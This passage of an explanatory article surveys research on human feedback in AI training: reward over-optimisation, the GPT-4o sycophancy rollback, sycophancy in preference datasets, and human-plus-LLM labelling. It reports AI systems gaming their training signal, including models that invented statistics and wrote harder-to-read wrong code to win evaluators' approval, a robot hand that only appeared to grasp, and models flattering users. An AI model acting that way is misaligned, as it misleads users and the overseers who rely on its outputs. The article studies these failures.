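where α describes the early improvement and β how strongly over-optimisation sets in. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gains 0.75 points at d = 1 and reaches its peak of 1 point at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. At d = 3 the gain is back to 0.75, and at d = 4 nothing is left. The researchers arrived at the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

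Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A drift penalty like InstructGPT's had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not help the model reach a higher gold score, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Collecting new comparisons during training should help more, because people can then judge the kind of answers the model has started to give. If developers cover the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each round, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd log k. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction from simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

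The same curve appears when developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgements in place of people's. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. They found that it grows roughly in proportion to

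√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. The logarithm makes additional data much less valuable. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%, provided that K is large enough. In their experiments, too, a model with 70 billion parameters played the part of the annotators.

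None of this work covers mistakes by the annotators. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, because people judged it from what they could see. In such a case, the reward model can predict human judgement perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour.

### Wrong answers that people approved

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes it harder for people to notice a model's mistakes. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct,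 and could write tests and run the program.

The researchers trained two reading models. One learned from a reward model based on people's untimed assessments of similar arguments. The other learned from a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two chatbots. Programming had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. The evaluators judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

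| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, assessments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. For programming, approval and evaluator error rose by almost the same amount. If accuracy had not changed at all, this would mean that nearly all the additional approvals went to wrong programs. In the first reading experiment, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

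The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics and quotations, and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on running tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt.

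The evaluators spent slightly more time on programs after the models' training than before, and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct. Accuracy improved, and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

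It is less clear how far the result extends. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long for most people to read in three minutes, and people with more time might have caught many of the errors. The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now obsolete. The programming result is also weak evidence about rankings, since two automatic tests supplied the reward. However, the tests correlated with the evaluators' judgements almost as strongly (0.59) as the evaluators' judgements correlated with each other (0.63).

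Still, these evaluators would have told a developer that RLHF had worked. InstructGPT's main results are also human preferences, from annotators who had not written the prompts and did not always know what the customer wanted. Its gains on TruthfulQA make it unlikely that the model only became more persuasive, but a preference of 85% does not mean that its answers were correct more often. Raters may also favour sycophantic answers, which flatter them or agree with them when they need correction.

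### Human rankings in current training

RLHF is now one of three main methods for turning a language model into a usable assistant, according to Lambert. Fine-tuning on examples teaches the format of answering questions. Preference training, which includes RLHF, mainly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify. Some of its comparisons now come from AI feedback, where a model judges the answers instead of a person. Reinforcement learning improves performance on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer and assign the reward. Lambert notes that much of the latest research stays inside large companies, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much human ranking goes into a leading model.

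*FLOORA* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka et al., 2026) combined all three methods in a small model that designs floor plans for apartment buildings. Given a building's outline, the model drew four plans. One of ten practising architects rated and ranked them, then corrected the best. This produced about 10,000 corrected plans for fine-tuning and 90,000 comparisons for a reward model. Automatic checks tested, for example, whether rooms overlapped, whether they filled the outline and whether apartments were large enough.

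Before any feedback from architects, the 0.6-billion-parameter model satisfied all the checks on 23.8% of real building outlines in a single attempt. Fine-tuning on the corrected plans raised this to 37.4% but lowered the success rate on computer-generated outlines from 90.2% to 48.7%. Reinforcement learning with the automatic checks alone reached 74.7% on the real outlines, and adding the architects' rankings raised this to 79.3%.

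The checks cannot measure everything that architects care about, so the researchers also had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the plans. Its choices had matched the architects' on 77.5% of 10,000 earlier pairs. Gemini more often chose the plans of a 410-million-parameter model when that model was trained without the rankings, but for larger models it increasingly chose the plans of those trained with them. The researchers conclude that a model needs enough capacity to benefit from the architects' judgement.

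FLOORA also shows over-optimisation with rankings from real experts. When the learned reward had no upper limit, it outweighed the automatic checks, and the score for geometric correctness ended at about 0.38 out of 1, compared with about 0.85 when the researchers limited the learned reward to between −1 and 1. The architects had instructions to put geometric and architectural correctness ahead of minor labelling problems, so they would probably have given low ranks to many of the plans from the unlimited version.

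Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues retrained the model on the first 1,500 examples, then the first 3,000, and so on up to 9,000, to see how much each additional batch of feedback helped. They report diminishing returns and suggest that developers could watch for this to decide when to stop paying experts. That conclusion seems premature for real buildings, because the largest gains came at 3,000 and 9,000 examples, and 9,000 was the last point they tested. Performance leveled off early only on the computer-generated outlines.

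The amount of feedback and the stage of collection also changed together. The researchers updated the model between rounds, so the architects corrected better plans as the project went on. The last 1,500 examples may have helped because they enlarged the dataset, or because they addressed mistakes the improved model was still making. The second explanation would fit Gao and colleagues' prediction about fresh comparisons. Testing it would require training on equal numbers of early and late examples. Training on random samples of different sizes, drawn from all the rounds, would show the effect of quantity alone.

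## Users' thumbs up and down in the GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI paid about 40 people to rank InstructGPT's answers, but ChatGPT's users rate answers for free by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. In April 2025, OpenAI added these ratings to the rewards that trained an update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

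### What users' ratings can tell a developer

Users know what they wanted from an answer, whereas InstructGPT's annotators sometimes had to guess what a customer meant. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) consider users the best judges of answers to their own questions, but point out that a company has little control over the quality of their ratings. The company can check hired annotators by giving them some questions with known answers, but ChatGPT's users choose their own questions and have no particular reason to rate carefully.

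Cai and Li propose a check for the cases in which ChatGPT shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The answers would come from two different models, one of them known to be stronger. If careful people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, picks it with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

With μ = 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, and a user who clicks at random picks it 50% of the time. The company can estimate each user's attentiveness from past choices and drop the ratings of careless users. Dropping those ratings would not remove the preference for flattery from the data, because if the stronger model also flattered more, users who enjoyed flattery would look especially attentive.

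A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries less information than a comparison because the user rates one answer without an alternative. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because a user who does not notice a mistake may be happy with the answer.

### From training to rollback

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to a model separately, then combines them into one update. Training includes reinforcement learning, which rewards answers for being correct, helpful, safe and popular with users, among other things. The April update combined changes to how feedback was used, the model's memory of users and how recent its data was, and introduced a reward based on users' thumbs up and down.

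The updated model generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process.

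OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It launched the model because users in the trial had responded well, and later said the decision was "the wrong call".

The trial was a weak check on the new reward because it measured some of the same behaviour. Training had rewarded answers that earned a thumbs-up, and the trial also counted thumbs, along with users' choices between answers and how they used ChatGPT. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery could therefore do well in both training and the trial. The tweet classifier had a similar problem, since the same experts labelled its training and test data. The expert testers' judgement of the GPT-4o update was more independent, but their description, "slightly off", was vague, and OpenAI does not report how often similar concerns about earlier updates turned out to be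 unfounded.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI established that the update made the model more sycophantic and that its tests had missed this, but it was less certain about the cause. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May gave an "early assessment" that several changes, each beneficial when tested alone, may have caused the problem together. OpenAI believed that these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.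 It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The account reports no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so it is unknown how much that data contributed.

### How an extra signal can reverse a choice

In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is the primary score plus the approval score multiplied by a weight.

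| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.00 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.12 | 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.22 |

The honest answer scores 0.3 higher than the flattering one on the primary reward and 0.5 lower on approval, so the flattering answer gets the higher total reward once the weight on approval exceeds 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Above that weight, training would teach the model to flatter, even though neither the answers nor the users' opinions have changed.

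In the same example, two changes that are harmless separately do harm together. Raising the weight on approval from 0.5 to 0.55 leaves the honest answer ahead, 1.02 to 0.995. Reducing the weight on the primary reward from 1 to 0.9 alone also leaves it ahead, 0.92 to 0.90. With both changes, the flattering answer wins, 0.945 to 0.94, so testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem. The example makes OpenAI's early assessment plausible but does not show that it is correct.

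### Does human feedback teach flattery?

People often explain sycophancy by saying that raters like flattery and models learn to supply it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic looked for evidence of this. They first tested five AI assistants trained partly on human feedback and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

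The researchers then examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive the answers were, and a statistical model used these features to predict the workers' choices. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors, though truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, so all else being equal, workers would choose an answer that agreed with the user at most about 56% of the time.

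Training on such preferences had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise writing that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistakes, such as attributing a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath. However, it was already sycophantic beforehand, so earlier training had probably contributed. Repeated mistakes became less common when the researchers instead generated up to 32 answers from another model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. That reward model had learned from both human and AI judgements, so it is harder to attribute the sycophancy to the human ones.

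Sharma and colleagues also asked crowd workers to choose between two replies to a user who believed something false. One reply agreed convincingly with the user, and the other corrected the user and explained why. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They could not look anything up, and the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096. The workers did not hold the false beliefs, so the sycophantic replies did not flatter them. Their mistakes therefore suggest that raters sometimes reward sycophancy because they cannot tell that the user is wrong.

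### When agreement is the right answer

A preference for agreement is no problem if the user is right. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. An LLM judged whether each user's claims were valid, invalid, contested or something else, then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement.

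The researchers applied this to HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, another Meta dataset. Each choice in Community Alignment is among four answers, so the researchers split it into pairs. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| Dataset | Pairs | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap |
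|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF figure is close to the upper limit of 56% implied by Sharma and colleagues' analysis, although that analysis held other features constant.

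Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, the gaps shrank to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. But the averages hide large differences between kinds of claims:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
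| Contested, about morals or relationships | 14.7 | 19.6 | 3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured the answers that agreed more, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured those that agreed less. These figures may be imprecise, because the paper says only that each is based on more than 100 pairs. With 100 pairs, the margin of error would be roughly 15 points, so Community Alignment's −2.3 could easily be zero or positive. The difference between the two datasets is larger than this margin.

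### How the people were asked

Untrained visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for whichever answer they like, whereas the crowd workers for the HH-RLHF dataset chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe a more controlled process for Community Alignment. They hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, at $28 to $90 an hour. Annotators went through a training phase and attention tests, and explained their choices in 44% of the 233,319 comparisons. People also checked the quality of the explanations. Having to give a reason might make someone reconsider an answer that merely feels pleasant.

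Zhang and colleagues also changed the answers that annotators chose from. They had surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and found a wide range of values, whereas 21 language models mostly gave secular, individualistic answers. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and every answer is secular, an annotator who would prefer religious comfort cannot show it. For the first message of each conversation, the researchers therefore prompted a model to write three answers reflecting different values and added one ordinary answer.

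In a separate experiment, researchers applied this method to existing prompts and had GPT-4o choose the answers that best matched a given set of values. Models fine-tuned on these choices expressed the values better than the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. When GPT-4o chose from ordinary answers instead, the result was close to chance. The same limit may apply to flattery, because people cannot choose a correction if every answer agrees with them.

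Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the annotators' role contributed to the different results. This is plausible, but the datasets also contain different conversations, claims and answers. Chatbot Arena usually compares two different models, so a voter may prefer the more agreeable answer because it is better written. Who wrote the messages does not neatly explain the contrast either, because Community Alignment's annotators also wrote many of their own. The language of the conversations does not seem to be the reason, since the gap was only 0.7 points in Community Alignment's English conversations.

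A firm causal conclusion would require showing the same answers to people randomly assigned to different instructions, much as Kern and colleagues did with labelling screens. Ideally, an independent team would run the experiment, because three of the study's authors had also helped create Community Alignment. The grading is also uncertain because the LLM graders often disagreed about individual answers, although two other graders also found small positive gaps for Community Alignment, of 1.5 and 3.4 points.

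Even a small preference could matter if training amplified it, as happens in reward over-optimisation. The study did not train models on the three datasets, so it cannot show how much sycophancy they would produce. It also did not include ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Chatbot Arena is probably the closest match to those ratings, since its voters are also untrained users rating answers to their own messages, and its result on invalid moral claims is a reason for caution.

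Replacing people with an AI judge does not necessarily solve the problem, because both can reward agreement by mistake, depending on what developers ask them to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities that they expected to encourage sycophancy. The judge's instructions for "social harmony" were to reward answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user was wrong. After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the judge rewarded these qualities and 36.9% when it rewarded their opposites. With 20 randomly chosen qualities, rewarding them sometimes led to more inappropriate agreement than rewarding their opposites and sometimes to less.

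### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to its expert testers' judgement and to let some users volunteer to try models earlier.

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI then trained directly against sycophancy. It scored the model's answers in conversations resembling real ChatGPT use and used the scores as a reward. On a fixed test where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the two main GPT-5 models scored 0.052 and 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers from the faster GPT-5 model were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had trained the model to do well on a similar score, so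 independent tests would be better evidence.

OpenAI also broadened its checks beyond flattery. In October 2025, it updated ChatGPT with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and it reports that responses falling short of its standards in sensitive conversations fell by 65% to 80%. By the release of GPT-5.1, its standard safety review included new tests for emotional dependence and for conversations with people showing signs of delusions or mania.

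### Sycophancy in late 2026

In an October 2026 study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing inappropriately. GPT-4o did so about 28% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 5%, which supports OpenAI's claim of progress. Rates across all 14 models ranged from 0.2% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate for every model, by seven points on average, and brought GPT-4o to about 46%. A profile of someone else made little difference. This fits OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. However, the profiles were artificial, and the effect on real users may be smaller.

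Longer conversations produced more failures. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had an LLM play users who exchanged five messages with a model and adapted to its replies. In one scenario, a user anxious about a performance review pressed the model to justify manipulating test data. Eight models current in September 2026 each failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the 390 sycophancy scenarios. GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4%, but five of the eight failed roughly half or more. Almost all the failures (94%) came after the first reply.

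These rates don't mean that models became more sycophantic during 2026, because FIGS is harder than ordinary conversation and counts lesser faults, such as excessive praise or an objection buried among minor edits. The test applies repeated pressure, and when the researchers had two versions of a scenario and another model failed only one, they kept the version it failed.

Instructing the models to put accuracy first reduced GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%, but it also made both models colder. In a separate set of 110 scenarios, Gemini's failures to respond properly to what users shared about their feelings and circumstances rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that also asked for proportionate warmth reduced Gemini's sycophancy failures to 24.9% without making it colder. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules,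 so it may work less well elsewhere.

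## Labelling with a model's help

A person comparing two chatbot answers may miss a factual error that a web search would reveal, and an AI judge may reward the wrong qualities. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people and models label comparisons together, then trained eight reward models on the results.

### How Skywork divided the work

Skywork AI collected 40 million pairs of answers from more than 40 public sources. Each pair was labelled with the better answer, but LLMs had assigned many of these labels and nobody knew which to trust.

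People took part only in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. LLMs first described each pair: the type of task, whether one answer was objectively better, how controversial the choice was, and what to look for in a good answer. Fewer than 20 trained annotators checked some of the pairs with the help of these descriptions, and their labels became the gold labels. LLMs labelled other pairs for training. In each round, the team

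- trained a reward model on the LLM-labelled pairs and tested it on the gold ones;
- searched the unchecked pairs for ones similar to those the reward model had got wrong or was unsure about;
- had several LLMs label these new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples, and combined their answers.

The number of similar pairs retrieved depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the answer people had preferred. If p was 0.5 or less, the search returned up to eight pairs. Otherwise it returned up to 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs for p = 0.6 and one for p = 0.95. Active learning that selects pairs by entropy would skip a pair with p = 0.05, because the model is confident. Skywork's method would count that pair as a serious mistake and search for up to eight similar ones, but it needs human labels to identify the mistake.

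The second stage was automatic and covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs. The team trained another reward model on the gold labels alone. A pair kept its original label if this gold model agreed with it and either the LLM judges or the best reward model from the first stage did too. About 26 million pairs were left after this filtering. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed by swapping the better and worse answers.

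The best model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on seven tests of reward models, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. The annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That adds up to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, less than half a percent of the number of training pairs.

### What the people added

Liu and colleagues tested which parts of the process mattered by starting with a reward model trained on an initial set of pairs and adding new pairs filtered in different ways. Filtering by LLMs alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation added 2.3 points, and showing the LLMs similar human-labelled examples added another 0.9.

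The 0.1 may say more about this project than about LLM judges in general. LLMs had already labelled much of the data, so a second opinion from similar models may have contributed little. The judges also improved during the project. When Liu and colleagues combined all the LLMs they had used, including later and stronger ones, the group averaged 86.0 on the seven tests. That is about the same as the best reward model trained only on the 26 million pairs, though below the 88.6 of a version that also learned from rejected pairs with their labels reversed. (Most of those tests have labels that were themselves partly machine-made, which could favour LLM judges.)

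In a separate test, the same annotators worked with different amounts of help. The starting model scored 71.0.

| What the annotators had | Score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also the LLM's description and criteria | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, LLMs and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each condition. Reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the choice of pairs could explain the 0.4 points gained from unaided judgement, but not the 3.2.

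But the 3.2 reflects human judgement aided by search engines and LLMs. The rules required annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and to have an LLM run any code. They could also consult leading LLMs on other matters, as long as they made the final decision themselves. For many pairs with an objectively better answer, an LLM had marked each answer as correct or incorrect before the annotator read it. The rest of the process, including the LLM labelling, stayed in place under all three conditions.

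Both tests covered only the first of the eight rounds, because repeating the whole process without one of its parts would have taken too long. Liu and colleagues ran a rougher comparison over all eight rounds, in which LLMs and a reward model filtered the same data without human guidance. The final score was 74.2, compared with 79.0 with human guidance and 72.2 with no filtering. The gap widened when they also reversed the rejected labels and trained on them, with scores of 74.5 without human guidance and 83.0 with it. The version without human guidance seems to have used a reward model from the main project, which human labels had helped to select, so the comparison may understate what people contributed.

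### Reviewing a model's suggestions

Many projects use a simpler arrangement, in which a model proposes a label and a person approves or changes it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this on 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccines. Annotators marked which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends, appeared in each excerpt. People often interpret such themes differently, and agreement in a preliminary test was low to moderate.

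The whole experiment involved 410 crowd workers from the research platform Prolific and more than 7,000 annotations. Each worker took part in only one condition and labelled about 20 excerpts, and five workers labelled each excerpt. One group worked without suggestions. Three others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, one as plain text, one as text that named AI as the source, and one as choices already highlighted on the form. The researchers repeated the plain-text condition twice, once with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B and once with suggestions from GPT-4 on conversations from Boston.

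The suggestions did not save time. Annotators took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's. Some of the extra time may have gone into answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which the unaided group was not asked. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple check questions about as often as the others.

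A majority of annotators chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 suggested when they couldn't see its suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could, depending on the format. So annotators accepted roughly 70% to 80% of the suggestions that an unaided majority would have passed over. All five annotators chose 8% of the suggested themes when working unaided and 38% when the form highlighted them in advance. Agreement rose because everyone had seen the same suggestions, although researchers usually take high agreement as a sign of reliable labels.

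Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. An annotator who sees a plausible theme may check only whether it is acceptable. ImageNet's workers were in a similar position because they judged one proposed label at a time.

Some of the changes may have been improvements, since a person choosing among 20 themes can easily overlook one, and a suggestion can remind them of it. The experiment had no independent expert labels to check the answers against, so it cannot separate reminders from anchoring. Either way, the suggestions could change a study's conclusions. Unaided annotators found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four excerpts, which made it the least common personal motive for vaccination. With GPT-4's suggestions in plain text, they found it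 in 19, and it tied for second most common.

The largest practical danger is in testing. GPT-4's average F1 was 47 out of 100 when measured against the majority labels of unaided annotators, but 79 when the same GPT-4 labels were measured against those of people who had reviewed its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 44 to 79 when people had reviewed Llama's suggestions. A better model could look worse than GPT-4 on a test set labelled with GPT-4's help if it disagreed with GPT-4's mistakes. A developer can avoid this by having people label the test set before they see any model's answers.

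### Why a model's help worked better at Skywork

About three quarters of Skywork's pairs had an objectively better answer, often because the other contained a factual error or faulty code. Annotators can check for such errors by searching or running the code, and the result can give them a reason to overrule a model. They have no similar way to check whether a New Yorker's remark expresses "resilience, connection and hope".

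Skywork's own figures suggest this difference matters. Liu and colleagues relabelled some of their gold pairs using several methods and counted how often the new label matched the original.

| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without LLM tools | 81% | 76% |
| People and LLMs | 87% | 77% |
| People and LLMs, with similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

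Adding LLMs to human work raised agreement with the original labels by six points on objective pairs but only one point on subjective pairs. People working with tools had produced those labels, so the comparison favours similar methods.

The procedures differed too. Skywork's annotators were a small trained group, later joined by some of the paper's authors, and could discard pairs they could not decide on. Schroeder's annotators worked for about half an hour on an unfamiliar list of themes. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that experts, or people from the community being studied, might resist suggestions better, but they did not test this. Skywork also gave people criteria and ways to find evidence, whereas the New York annotators saw only a proposed answer. This contrast is only partial, because LLMs had also given verdicts on many of Skywork's objective pairs in advance. Its annotators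 may have anchored on those verdicts, and Liu and colleagues did not check whether they had.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. Liu and colleagues trained reward models and tested them on outside benchmarks, while Schroeder and colleagues trained no models and measured how far the labels moved towards the suggestions. Labels can move towards a model's answers and still be good training data if those answers are mostly right. To find out which difference matters most, researchers would have to give the same annotators both factual and interpretive tasks, and randomly vary whether they received a suggested answer, evidence or neither.

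### Annotators who use chatbots unasked

Some annotators get a model's help without telling anyone. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest estimate, based on 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had agreed to share their chat histories. The researchers matched the chats to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026, covering surveys and experiments as well as labelling tasks.

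Workers had used ChatGPT on 1% of the submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, the 21 heaviest users (5% of workers) accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Even those 21 used it on only about 6% of their submissions, by a rough calculation from the published figures. The rate did not detectably rise over the three years.

The 1% figure may be too low because most of these workers also used other AI services, whose use the study could not measure. It may be too high for Prolific as a whole because everyone in the sample was a regular ChatGPT user. It also averages over very different tasks. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short answers, which have no writing style that could reveal AI use. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions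 clearly forbidding AI.

Other platforms can be much worse. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They flagged people who copied questions and pasted in outside text, pasted text into every written answer, or admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. With so few people, the true Prolific rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The Mechanical Turk figure may partly reflect organised groups, since 41% of the responses there came from closely related internet addresses. Some people may also have answered the AI question carelessly.

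Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use, but the researchers estimated that at least about 28% of the answers still involved it. Another 29% of the answers were worthless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. People who had relied on a chatbot may have put in no effort once they couldn't use it.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had seen answers they believed an LLM had generated, and six of the 44 had left such answers in their data without any special treatment. The figures don't show how many answers were LLM-generated.

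In a labelling project, a few answers pasted from a chatbot can do more harm than the same number of random mistakes. If two of three annotators copy the same answer from a chatbot, that answer wins the majority vote, and the developer has paid human rates for a machine label. If these labels become the gold standard, models similar to that chatbot will also score too high, much as GPT-4 did in Schroeder's experiment.

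However, honest crowd labels are not always better than machine labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that, on texts from 14 published studies, 165 American crowd workers agreed with other human coders less often than LLMs did. Half the texts were ones on which the LLMs agreed most with each other, which may have helped the LLMs.

### AI feedback or human feedback?

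Developers can also replace the annotators with a model that chooses the better answer. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared training on this AI feedback with training on human preferences in three text generation tasks. Both methods improved the model by a similar amount, and people who compared the resulting models' answers preferred each about equally often. AI feedback helped even when the judge was the model they were about to train. That judge could not have supplied knowledge that the model lacked, so the model probably improved because recognising a good answer is easier than writing one.

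Lee and colleagues used AI labels to train a model that had not yet learned from preferences. Skywork used them to clean data that LLMs had often labelled already, so the gain of 0.1 points from LLM curation there does not necessarily contradict Lee's result. Lee's result also shows only that people liked the answers equally well, which would be weaker evidence of equal quality on longer or harder tasks, where people cannot easily spot mistakes.

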